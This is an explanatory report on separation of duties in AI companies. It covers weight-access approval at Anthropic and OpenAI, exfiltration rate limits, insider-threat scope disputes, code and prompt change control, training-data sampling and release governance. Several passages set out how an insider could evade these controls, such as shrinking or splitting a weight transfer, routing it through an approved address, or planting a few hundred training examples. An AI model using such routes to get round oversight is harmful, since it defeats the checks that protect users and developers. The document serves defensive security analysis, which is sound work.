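# Separation of duties in AI companies

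## What separation of duties means in an AI company

Separation of duties means dividing the steps of a task among different people or teams so that none of them can complete it alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends this to firms that build the most advanced AI models. In its July 2024 brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, the Forum says that no single person or team should be able to carry out "operations that have a broad impact on an overall system", and that this reduces the risk of fraud and error.

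The entry is one sentence long. The Forum based the brief on its member companies' publications and on talks with their security experts, and did not measure how much fraud or error the rule prevents. The Forum also warns that its recommendations may not apply to every firm in every situation. A company that adopts the rule therefore has to decide which operations have a broad impact and where to divide the work between teams. Auditors have had to answer the same questions about money, and the rule is easiest to understand when applied to cash.

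### Four people and one payment

Auditors usually call separation of duties "segregation of duties". *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, describes four employees who share the handling of incoming cash. Suppose a resident pays an $80 water bill. Robert collects the money and takes it to the bank, so he has custody of it. Angela enters the payment in the accounting records. Michael checks that the day's full deposit reached the bank on time, which accountants call reconciliation. Beth has the power to authorise transactions, so she can sign cheques and move money between accounts, but she has no access to customers' payments.

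Robert can still steal the $80, but he will have trouble hiding it. If he writes a receipt and keeps the cash, the deposit will be $80 short and Michael will notice. If he writes no receipt, the resident's account will still show that she owes $80, and she will complain when the next bill arrives. But if Robert could also adjust customers' accounts, he could pocket the cash and mark her bill down by $80, and nobody would have a reason to look. The auditor's office calls this a write-off scheme and describes many others like it, each of which depends on one employee holding two jobs that should be separate. Michael's check also catches honest mistakes, because the two men's figures will not match if Robert miscounts the drawer.

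Separation of duties assumes that two or more employees are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US federal auditor, asks managers to keep authority, custody and accounting apart. It also concedes that this cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because employees can act together.

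GAO applies the rule to computers as well as money. No individual should control all the critical stages of a process, and one way to prevent that is to have different people design, test and install a new system. An AI model is a system that people design, test and install, so the rule extends easily to AI companies.

### Two-person approval and least privilege

The Forum lists two other principles beside separation of duties, and the three are easy to confuse. One is two-person approval, which requires a second authorised person to consent to a single action. (The Forum calls this "quorum-based access"; others write "multi-party authorisation" or "dual control".) The other is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access that its work requires. The US standards institute NIST also has a separate entry for each principle in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information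 Systems and Organizations*.

Two engineers on the same team can approve each other's changes to a live model. Each change satisfies two-person approval, but the team still controls the whole operation from request to result. The approver may face the same deadline as the requester or share the same misunderstanding of what the change does. The Forum's definition of separation of duties applies to teams as well as individuals, so it excludes this arrangement. The system in Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, where an employee must ask a coworker for time-limited access, is two-person approval in this sense.

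Two-person approval is still worth having. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues write in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on Google's practice, that it protects against an insider who acts alone and against the takeover of a single workstation. But they warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, or from somebody standing over the desk. A reviewer on another team, with another manager, has less to fear from refusing but also knows less about the work, and Barrett and colleagues think close peers are best placed to spot well-disguised abuse.

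Least privilege limits each person's access to what their job requires, but it doesn't determine how many people a task needs. If a company makes one engineer responsible for an entire release, she can have access to every part of it without breaking the rule, because her job requires it. A company applies separation of duties earlier, when it decides what each job includes, and then uses least privilege to set the access for that job. Separation of duties also applies to software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with their own tools and access.

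When the Forum's 2024 brief discusses insiders, the employees and contractors who already have legitimate access, it recommends least privilege and two-person approval but oddly omits separation of duties.

### Why one action can reach every user

A dishonest clerk can reach only the accounts she handles, but an AI company serves the same model, with the same instructions, to very large numbers of people, so a single action there can affect all of them at once. Such actions mainly involve the model weights, the training data, the system prompt and the release pipeline.

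Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explains that someone who copies them can skip training, the expensive part, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. They still need computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. They can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

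A company can divide control over weights much more easily than control over what an engineer remembers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can keep weights as a discrete file on secured servers, whereas research know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

Training data shape a model's weights, so changing the data changes the model. In 2025 OpenAI relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to train an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, this weakened other training signals that had limited flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

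The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user's message. Editing it doesn't require retraining the model. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that later tests found a 3 percent drop in quality. Anthropic says the change affected three models before the company reversed it on 20 April. The harm was unintended, so the change is an example of the "error" half of the Forum's promise.

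The release pipeline is the series of steps and programs that takes a model from training to the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes testing many small adjustments independently, combining them into one updated model and then evaluating that model for launch. Whoever controls how the adjustments are combined or which model is installed decides what users get, and anyone who can rewrite the pipeline can remove its checks.

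### What fraud covers

The Forum does not define "fraud". GAO defines it as "obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation". Theft of model weights fits GAO's category of misappropriation of assets, at least where the thief lies to get access or to hide the theft. Falsified test results fit its category of fraudulent reporting, which includes non-financial reports. A tester who records a pass for a safety test that the model failed is misstating a record that others rely on. Ordinary financial fraud, such as payments to a fake supplier, is also possible in an AI company.

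An employee who secretly trains a model to recommend a friend's product gains something of value, but one who secretly adds a political slant to the system prompt may gain nothing that an auditor would recognise. Both hide from their employer how they have changed the model, and the same division of work makes both changes harder to make. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* counts an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials as an insider risk. A rule that limits what one employee can do also limits what an outsider can do with that employee's account.

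### A model release before and after the split

A young company might have five teams for releasing a model, all sharing one set of administrator permissions. One team trains the model, one tests it, one approves it, one installs it on the live servers, and one reviews the logs of who did what. Because they share permissions, any team could do all five jobs. If the company then splits the permissions to match the work, each team can do only its own job.

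| Team | What it could do alone before the split | What it can still do alone after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Put an untested model live | Build a flaw into a model and submit it |
| Testing | Rewrite a failed result and release the model | Record a false result |
| Approval | Approve an untested model and install it | Sign against the evidence, or refuse a sound model |
| Installation | Install a file other than the approved one | Delay a release, or reinstall an older approved model |
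| Log review | Change the live model and delete the record | Miss an entry, or keep quiet about one |

The split works only if the computers enforce it. In this company the training team can write only to the store of unfinished models. Testers receive a copy that they can run but cannot alter. They file their results under the model's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters any weight. Approvers sign that fingerprint, and the live servers reject any file without a signed one, so the installation team cannot install a different file. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for configuration files, in which each file is signed independently of the program that installs it, so that an attacker who captures the installer still cannot send out a malicious file.

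Log reviewers can read the records but have no power over the model. Similarly, NIST says that staff who administer access should not also administer audits. Choosing which team the reviewers should belong to is harder. Google has mostly teammates review emergency access, since they know what normal work looks like. It centralises the search for outside intruders because a single team may see only a couple of odd events and miss the pattern.

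The approval team keeps the most worrying of the powers in the table's right-hand column. If the servers check only for a signature, an approver can release a model that failed its tests, even if the other teams did their jobs correctly. The company can close that gap by making the servers also require a passing test record. Knowingly releasing a failed model would then take both a false record from the testing team and a signature from the approval team.

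A flaw that the training team hides in the weights is harder to catch, because every later step depends on whether the tests cover it. OpenAI's testers had no explicit instructions to check for flattery when they examined the GPT-4o update. Catching honest mistakes depends heavily on whether each team reads what it receives. If an approver signs without opening the test results, the company has one fewer check than it thinks.

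Small firms will struggle to find enough people to separate duties. The Office of the Washington State Auditor wrote its handbook largely for offices with fewer than 20 or even 10 employees. It advises those that cannot divide the work to supervise it more closely and have it reviewed independently, perhaps by someone from a neighbouring government. A small AI company could also use an outside reviewer, but it would have to let that person see its records.

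The release example also leaves out copying the weights, which may be the operation AI companies fear most. A company can divide the five steps of a release among five teams, but copying is a single step that anyone who can read the whole file can take. To apply separation of duties to copying, the company has to create a second step, for instance by encrypting the file and giving one team the file and another the key. Alternatively, it can reduce the number of people who need to read the file. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights, so most staff can work through an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights.

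## Company documents on access to model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how their employees get access to model weights. At both companies an employee needs someone else's consent, which adds a second step to copying the weights that would not otherwise exist. The accounts describe how each company designed its system, but they include no figures on refused requests and no evidence that the system has ever stopped a theft. Both companies have let outsiders test their security. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), outside audits of the company's early designs produced important suggestions for improvement, but the company does not say what they were.

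### From standing access to requests

In July 2023 Anthropic proposed that nobody at an AI company should have standing access to critical systems. An employee with standing access can open the model weights at any time without asking anyone, and so can anyone who takes over the employee's account. Under the proposal, the employee would first have to ask a coworker, which Anthropic compared to opening a vault with two people's keys. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system that companies use to develop, train, host or deploy their most advanced models, and argued that even young companies could follow it.

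Anthropic also suggested that governments write the rule into their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Because many AI companies rent their computers from US cloud providers, Anthropic expected such contracts to work much like regulation of the whole market. Anthropic was still putting the rule into practice itself then.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". It also planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. The plan appears in the change log of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026).

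By May 2025 Anthropic said it had a working system, which it calls "two-party control". An employee who needs the weights goes through four steps:

1. She proves her identity with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough.
2. She gives a justification for the request.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time she makes it, so an old approval cannot cover a new request.
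4. Her access ends automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic's two reasons for the system are that a thief who captures one account is less likely to reach the weights and that security staff have less to watch. If only three people have approved access on a given day, activity from any other account would be suspicious, whereas if a hundred people had standing access, any of their accounts could be used to open the weights at three in the morning without looking odd.

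The steps cover granting access, and Anthropic does not describe anyone checking what the employee does once she has it. A stricter company could have a randomly chosen colleague read her code and commands before they run. The second person's check would then happen much closer to the moment when the weights could be copied, but it would also slow research, probably by a lot.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* still lists the control, which now covers "other sensitive resources" as well as weights. It also describes limits on what anyone can do with a stolen login. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even when the credentials are valid. As Anthropic describes it, the hourly login does not require a fresh approval,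 so it protects more against an outsider who has stolen a session than against an employee who misuses an approval she obtained honestly.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company built to handle employees' requests for access. Each resource has a policy that determines who may approve access to it, and the policy can be strict or loose depending on the resource. Access to storage that contains model weights requires "multi-party approval", though OpenAI does not say how many approvers are needed. Access to sensitive resources expires after a set period unless the employee renews it.

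Setting the approvers by policy could improve on asking "a coworker", because an employee who can choose her own approver will tend to choose someone who says yes. If the policy names the approvers, she has to persuade one of them. This helps less when the list is long, since a policy that accepts anyone on a team of forty leaves her plenty of choice.

OpenAI also built GPT-4 into AccessManager. When an employee searches for a resource, the model suggests a role that would give her access to it. For example, an employee who wants to read the logs of one training run might otherwise request a broad role she has heard of, which also opens the rest of the storage. The model can suggest a narrower role, which supports least privilege. People still review the request in case the model has suggested the wrong role.

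OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules for advanced models. Its security chapter lists multi-party approval among the protections for "unreleased model weights", along with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login and detailed logging. ("Unreleased" presumably covers all weights that OpenAI has not made public, including those of models that customers already use.) OpenAI also says that it screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. The chapter does not mention AccessManager, so it is unclear whether the 2024 system is still in use or what replaced it.

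### What the companies leave out

Both systems are forms of two-person approval. They would count as separation of duties if the approver had to come from another team, but neither company describes such a requirement.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | "A second party" (2025), "a second employee" (2026) | People whom a policy names for each resource |
| Must the approver come from another team? | Not stated | Not stated |
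| Who runs the access system? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Are there exceptions? | Yes, and the company says it is reducing them | Yes, with "appropriate compensating controls" |
| What happens in an emergency? | No procedure given | No procedure given |

Some of these gaps may be deliberate. Anthropic redacted part of its February 2026 footnote on two-person approval for public safety reasons, and OpenAI says it intentionally withholds details of how it detects intruders. A list of approvers would help an attacker decide whom to deceive, but it is harder to see how knowing that the approvers belong to a different team would help.

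Anthropic's October 2024 plan required the security team to review changes to infrastructure, but asked only for "employee approval" for access to model weights. Anthropic probably has enough staff for the security team to review that access too. According to the company, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025.

The people who run the access system matter as much as the approvers, because an administrator who can edit the list of approvers could add a friend to it, and one who can change the expiry time could turn an hour's access into standing access. Both companies require extra review for some changes to sensitive infrastructure code, but neither says whether the access system's rules are part of that code. If they are, no administrator could rewrite them alone.

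Exceptions can also let someone act without a second person's approval. When Anthropic announced its new protections, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do. The announcement covered more than 100 controls, so the exceptions may not have involved weights. OpenAI defends allowing exceptions because research sometimes requires rapid changes to infrastructure, and says that other safeguards should make up for them. For example, a team that needs to skip an approval might accept closer logging for a week. That would be reasonable if someone outside the team grants the exception and ends it on time, but OpenAI does not say who grants or ends exceptions.

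When a live model fails at night, the on-call engineer may need the weights to restore it but be unable to reach an approver. The company can leave the service down, or it can let the engineer proceed alone and review the access afterwards, as Google does. Anthropic and OpenAI very likely have a similar emergency exception, and anyone who can use it can bypass the ordinary approval.

### Limits on outgoing data

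Both companies require approval for access to the weights. They also restrict what can leave the computers where the weights are stored, which helps prevent theft if an approver makes a mistake or colludes with a thief.

Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its systems. The method relies on model weights being very large. An engineer's ordinary work may send out only small files, so a limit she hardly notices could make copying out the weights take days. The long transfer also gives security staff time to detect unusual traffic and block it.

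Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" but does not publish the limit, so the rates in this example are assumptions. Take a file of 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The transfer time is the size divided by the rate:

- At 10 gigabits per second, a fast data-centre connection, the copy takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.
- At 100 megabits per second it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.
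- At 10 megabits per second it takes about 18 and a half days.

A theft that takes 27 minutes could be over before anyone reads the alert, whereas staff would have more than two working weeks to notice one that takes 18 days.

A thief could improve these odds by storing each weight with fewer digits, which might halve the file size and the transfer time, though the model would lose some quality. She could also split the file and send the pieces from many machines at once, so the company has to limit the total flow as well as each connection. The limit has to be high enough for the model's answers to reach customers. The company also has to control who can raise the limit, because if one network engineer can do it alone, a single insider could still defeat it.

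In May 2025 Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and said it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. By February 2026 it was saying that the limits made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". It had also added technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter.

OpenAI restricts where data can be sent rather than how fast. Its network lets research computers send data only to internet addresses on an approved list, so a thief could not send the weights to her own server, even slowly. She could still try to send them through an approved address, for example if the list includes a storage service where she has a private account. A rate limit would slow that transfer, so the two methods work better together than alone.

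A stricter measure would be to cut the computers off from outside networks entirely. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years. In October it said it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would reduce productivity. It now plans to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

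### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard's security half requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Attackers include hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees, though a footnote considerably narrows which employees count.

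The footnote defines "basic" insider risk as risk from people who have no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" insider risk as risk from people who have standing access to such systems or "can request time-limited access" to them. Anthropic promised robust controls against the basic kind and put the sophisticated kind out of scope. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition does not involve skill or planning. A junior engineer with no special skills counts as a sophisticated insider if she can request temporary access.

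The standard excludes the people who can request access to the weights. This is awkward for a company that relies on two-person approval, because the approval system exists to check those same people. Anthropic still requires them to get a second person's consent, but it does not promise that this and its other controls would stop one of them from stealing the weights.

Anthropic added the exclusion by amending the footnote on 14 May 2025, about a week before it announced the protections. In its change log, Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" and recorded that the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Critics suspected that the company could not meet the old requirement and had weakened it in time for the release. The change log does not show whether they were right. Anthropic may have met the old requirement with temporary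 measures that it did not want to keep, or decided that the old wording required more than the risk justified.

Anthropic does not say how many people can request access, which determines whether the revision was minor. If only a few dozen engineers can, the company has excluded a group small enough to vet and watch closely, but if most of the technical staff can, it has excluded most of the employees who would know how to steal the weights. The exclusion may also weaken the protection against outsiders, since criminal groups often take over employees' accounts. Two-person approval reduces this risk because a colleague must also approve the thief's request and might ask the real employee about it.

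OpenAI has not stated in its documents which insiders it expects to stop, so the documents contain no comparable exclusion. Anthropic's critics could find the gap because Anthropic had written down a standard.

### Weights on other companies' computers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services, and their data centres hold copies of the weights. Anthropic's approval system covers requests from its own staff, but a cloud provider's employees work under the provider's rules. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including access approval for model deployments, protections against insider threats and audit logs.

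Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025) that this was probably not enough. The attackers listed in Anthropic's policy include "corporate espionage teams", and Habryka argued that such a team could work for one of the cloud providers, all of which compete with Anthropic in AI. With a senior executive's backing, the team could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. It could then read the weights out of the machine's memory, which Habryka considers feasible for a competent team with unlimited physical access. If so, Anthropic was not protected against an attacker named in its own policy.

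Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent, and he did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He objected that Anthropic had promised more in its policy than it delivered. His argument is weakest on the data centres, because he had no inside knowledge of what Anthropic and its partners had agreed. He inferred from the many regions where Claude was available that the weights were in ordinary facilities without extensive special precautions.

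Two members of Anthropic's staff replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the amendment of 14 May addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky also said that the amendment put this threat out of scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He also argued that the models of the time mainly posed a risk in the hands of individuals or small terrorist groups, so security that kept out most opportunistic thieves was enough.

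In these replies, a cloud provider's staff count as Anthropic's insiders. Habryka called that an extreme stretch of the word, and said the people he had consulted all took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that "insider" commonly covers anyone with authorised access, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had such access to the weights. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

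Later in the exchange, Karnofsky narrowed his position, writing that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process" them. On this reading, a data-centre worker who can touch the machines but has no permission to use the weights is back in scope. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. Habryka thought such protection unlikely. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gap in the design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of defeating defences of this kind.

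Karnofsky's narrower reading is more sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Clinton's second reply unless the executives Habryka had in mind count as authorised. The exchange also shows a limit of approval systems in general. Anthropic could divide control between two companies by keeping the weights encrypted in a partner's data centre and holding the key itself. But an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and its owner may then be able to read them. "Confidential computing" is meant to prevent this by protecting data inside the processor even from the machine's owner. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the company listed as possible projects a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a trial in which researchers would reach models only through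 an interface. In April it chose two different projects, one on isolated research environments and one on verifying which weights produced a given output.

### Anthropic's position in 2026

Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope in February 2026. Anthropic's risk report from that month defines them with the same phrase about "systems that process model weights", and the definition does not mention partners' employees. The report gives a blunter reason for the exclusion than the company's staff had given in the dispute. It says that stopping such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", whereas Karnofsky had argued that the current risk did not call for that level of protection.

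Anthropic also rewrote its policy that month and dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. Its risk reports now describe two-person approval for access to weights as one of its practices. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires the company to follow the practices described in those reports or report noteworthy departures from them. The company also plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

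Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt much stricter controls on insiders once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. At that point, Anthropic writes, even malicious employees with the highest level of access should get no significant help from their company's models in causing a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". They would have to cover more than theft, because an employee with enough access could use an unrestricted model, or alter one, without copying anything. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

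Anthropic's own plans rely more on monitoring. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. These searches can detect weight theft only after it has begun, so their value against it depends on how long it takes to copy the weights out. In October 2026, the company added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. These goals are part of a broad programme of security improvements with a target date of 1 July 2027. Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly reach the research threshold as soon as early 2027.

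## Company documents on changing, approving and releasing models

Changing the model that customers use takes several steps, whereas copying a model's weights takes one, so a company can involve a second person at more points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described how they divide the work of changing software among staff, but they have published much less about changes to system prompts and training data. Software can enforce many of the rules on code. Deciding whether to release a new model requires judgement, and the companies rely on committees and executives for that.

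### How a code change reaches a live model

Suppose an engineer wants a safety filter to block fewer harmless requests. She changes one line of code to raise the score at which the filter blocks a request. If she sets the score too high, by mistake or on purpose, the filter will also let through requests it should block.

An engineer submits an edit as a "commit", a recorded change with her name on it. Git, the program most software teams use to track changes, lets her type any name, so the name alone proves little. Anthropic therefore requires signed commits in the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Her computer signs the commit with a private key that only she should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the commit was signed with her private key and hasn't been altered since. The signature doesn't show that the edit is good, and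 a thief who has her private key can sign as her.

A colleague then reviews the edit. OpenAI requires multi-party approval before anyone can merge code into the "deployment branch", the version that goes into use. Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes but does not say which.

Anthropic also assigns ownership of "critical paths", the most important files and folders, to designated teams. Usually, a list matches each path to a team, and the repository blocks any change until someone on that team approves it. If the engineer works on speeding up the product and a safety team owns the filter, she cannot loosen it without the safety team's approval. Code ownership is the closest that Anthropic's rules on code come to separation of duties. It offers less protection if she belongs to the owning team, because a teammate can then approve the edit. The list is also a weak point, because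 anyone who can edit it alone could assign the filter to their own team.

Reviewers read source code, but the servers run a file that a program builds from that code. An engineer who built the file on her own laptop could add something no reviewer saw, so companies have an automated system build it and sign a record of which version of the code it used. Anthropic checks such signatures in its build pipeline, following an industry framework called SLSA. OpenAI limits who can create, open or start the pipelines for its research infrastructure, partly because those pipelines have access to passwords and keys.

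Google adds a check at installation called Binary Authorization for Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centres. Each service can have a policy, for example that its code must have passed review and come from a trusted build system. When someone asks Borg to start a program, the check compares the program's build record with the policy and can block the program. A file from an engineer's laptop has no valid record, so it fails the check regardless of the engineer's seniority. But a service's owners can choose to record violations without blocking them, and engineers can override the check in an emergency. To judge how well a service is protected, an auditor would need to know whether it blocks violations and how often engineers override the check.

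OpenAI stores the intended settings of its research infrastructure as code and reapplies them with every change, usually several times a day. If an insider alters a setting directly on a live machine, the alteration should therefore last hours instead of months, unless the insider also changes the code.

If the reviewer approves a bad line without reading it, all the later checks will confirm that it is the approved line. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

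### Prompts, training data and fine-tuning

When a company stores its system prompt with its code, the people who review code changes also see every edit to the prompt. The rules for code changes may not apply if the prompt is kept in a database that staff edit through an internal web page. Neither Anthropic's 2025 rules nor OpenAI's 2024 rules mention system prompts. Google's installation check covers configuration as well as programs, so it could cover a prompt that engineers ship as configuration, but Google designed the check for software in general.

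This gap is surprising because the prompt is the easiest part of a live model to change. One added line lowered the quality of Claude Code in April 2026, and unauthorised edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok caused public embarrassment in 2025. The companies may well have unpublished internal rules for prompts. Such a rule would be simple to write. It would treat the prompt as code and give it an owner outside the team that wants the change.

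Training data are harder to control because nobody can read them all. Anthropic tried a second check on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It reviewed a representative sample of the data and of the rewards, the scores that determine which answers a model learns to repeat. It looked for anything out of line with Claude's constitution, the company's public account of how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on a sample of training data also flagged nothing.

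That result is reassuring about widespread problems, but it says little about a small number of planted examples. Suppose an insider hides 200 bad examples among a million, and a reviewer reads a random 1,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the 200 is:

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1,000 ≈ 18 percent

The reviewer would have to read about 15,000 examples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a bad one, and would still have to recognise it. Restricting who can add data and recording each addition would probably protect better against a deliberate insider than sampling would. Anthropic's planned central records of AI development might provide part of this, since its current policy extends the AI searches to training data and processes that conflict with the constitution.

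Mistakes with data can also undermine checks by another team. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes criticisms of an Anthropic risk assessment that Claude made and the company published. A mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen the test questions may pass without being safe, even if the testers are entirely independent of the training team.

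The published rules on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, mostly concern when to repeat safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) provides for checking various versions of a model for meaningful new capabilities after a post-training run. Google repeats the full assessment only if it finds such capabilities and believes they could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. OpenAI plans to update its safety report on a model covered by EU law if further post-training materially changes what the model can do.

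These rules should catch a model that has become better at tasks such as designing weapons, but they would probably miss an employee who trained a model to favour one politician, because the model's capability scores might not change. To catch her, the company needs change control, with someone outside her team approving the data before training starts.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release. They differ in who can overrule whom.

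| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Internal experts, who also draft the risk report | Staff under the head of preparedness | Internal teams, with some outside testers |
| Who advises? | Internal reviewers and usually outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | The Launch Review forum |
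| Who above them can intervene? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is required in one case | The board's safety committee, which can delay a release | Not stated |
| Where can staff object? | To the officer, another executive or, in some cases, a board member | Not stated in its governance framework | Not stated |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk report is adequate and what that means for releases. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months instead of with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

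The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal-risk argument holds that a release adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, singles out this requirement as an additional form of oversight. A second approval is sensible here because a company that is afraid of falling behind will find this argument very attractive.

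The other two companies also allow such arguments. Google may consider what rival models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

An auditor would worry that one person at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves releases, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Anthropic partly makes up for this. Staff can take a complaint to at least one executive who does not report to her, and a complaint about her must also reach a board member. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, so she would have trouble hiding a weak one. Anthropic also commissions an outside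 review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), leadership can reject that recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The Safety Advisory Group's members are leaders from different parts of OpenAI, but presumably they all ultimately answer to the executives who can overrule them.

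Google has published the least about its decisions. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Products built on those models go through separate reviews. A council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks of AI, but Google does not describe it as approving releases. A member of GovAI's staff criticises the company's new governance section in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

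### Do the builders judge their own models?

All three companies decide for themselves whether the models they build are safe to sell. They are rather vague about how separate the people who build a model must be from the people who judge its safety. Anthropic assigns risk assessment to "internal subject matter experts" and does not exclude people who helped train the model.

At OpenAI, the head of preparedness works in the company's Safety Systems organisation. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job includes running capability tests, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards. Giving one office a role in all three is a weaker arrangement than having a separate group set the thresholds, but it still keeps these duties away from the people who train the model.

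The best evidence that a separate reviewer makes a difference comes from a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025. Anthropic asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review it. Both saw evidence that was not public. They agreed with the company's estimate of the risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Anthropic says it then substantially revised its account of how its models might cause harm, and changed some of its training. The reviewers had worked with the company through several rounds of revision, which probably improved the report but made them somewhat less independent.

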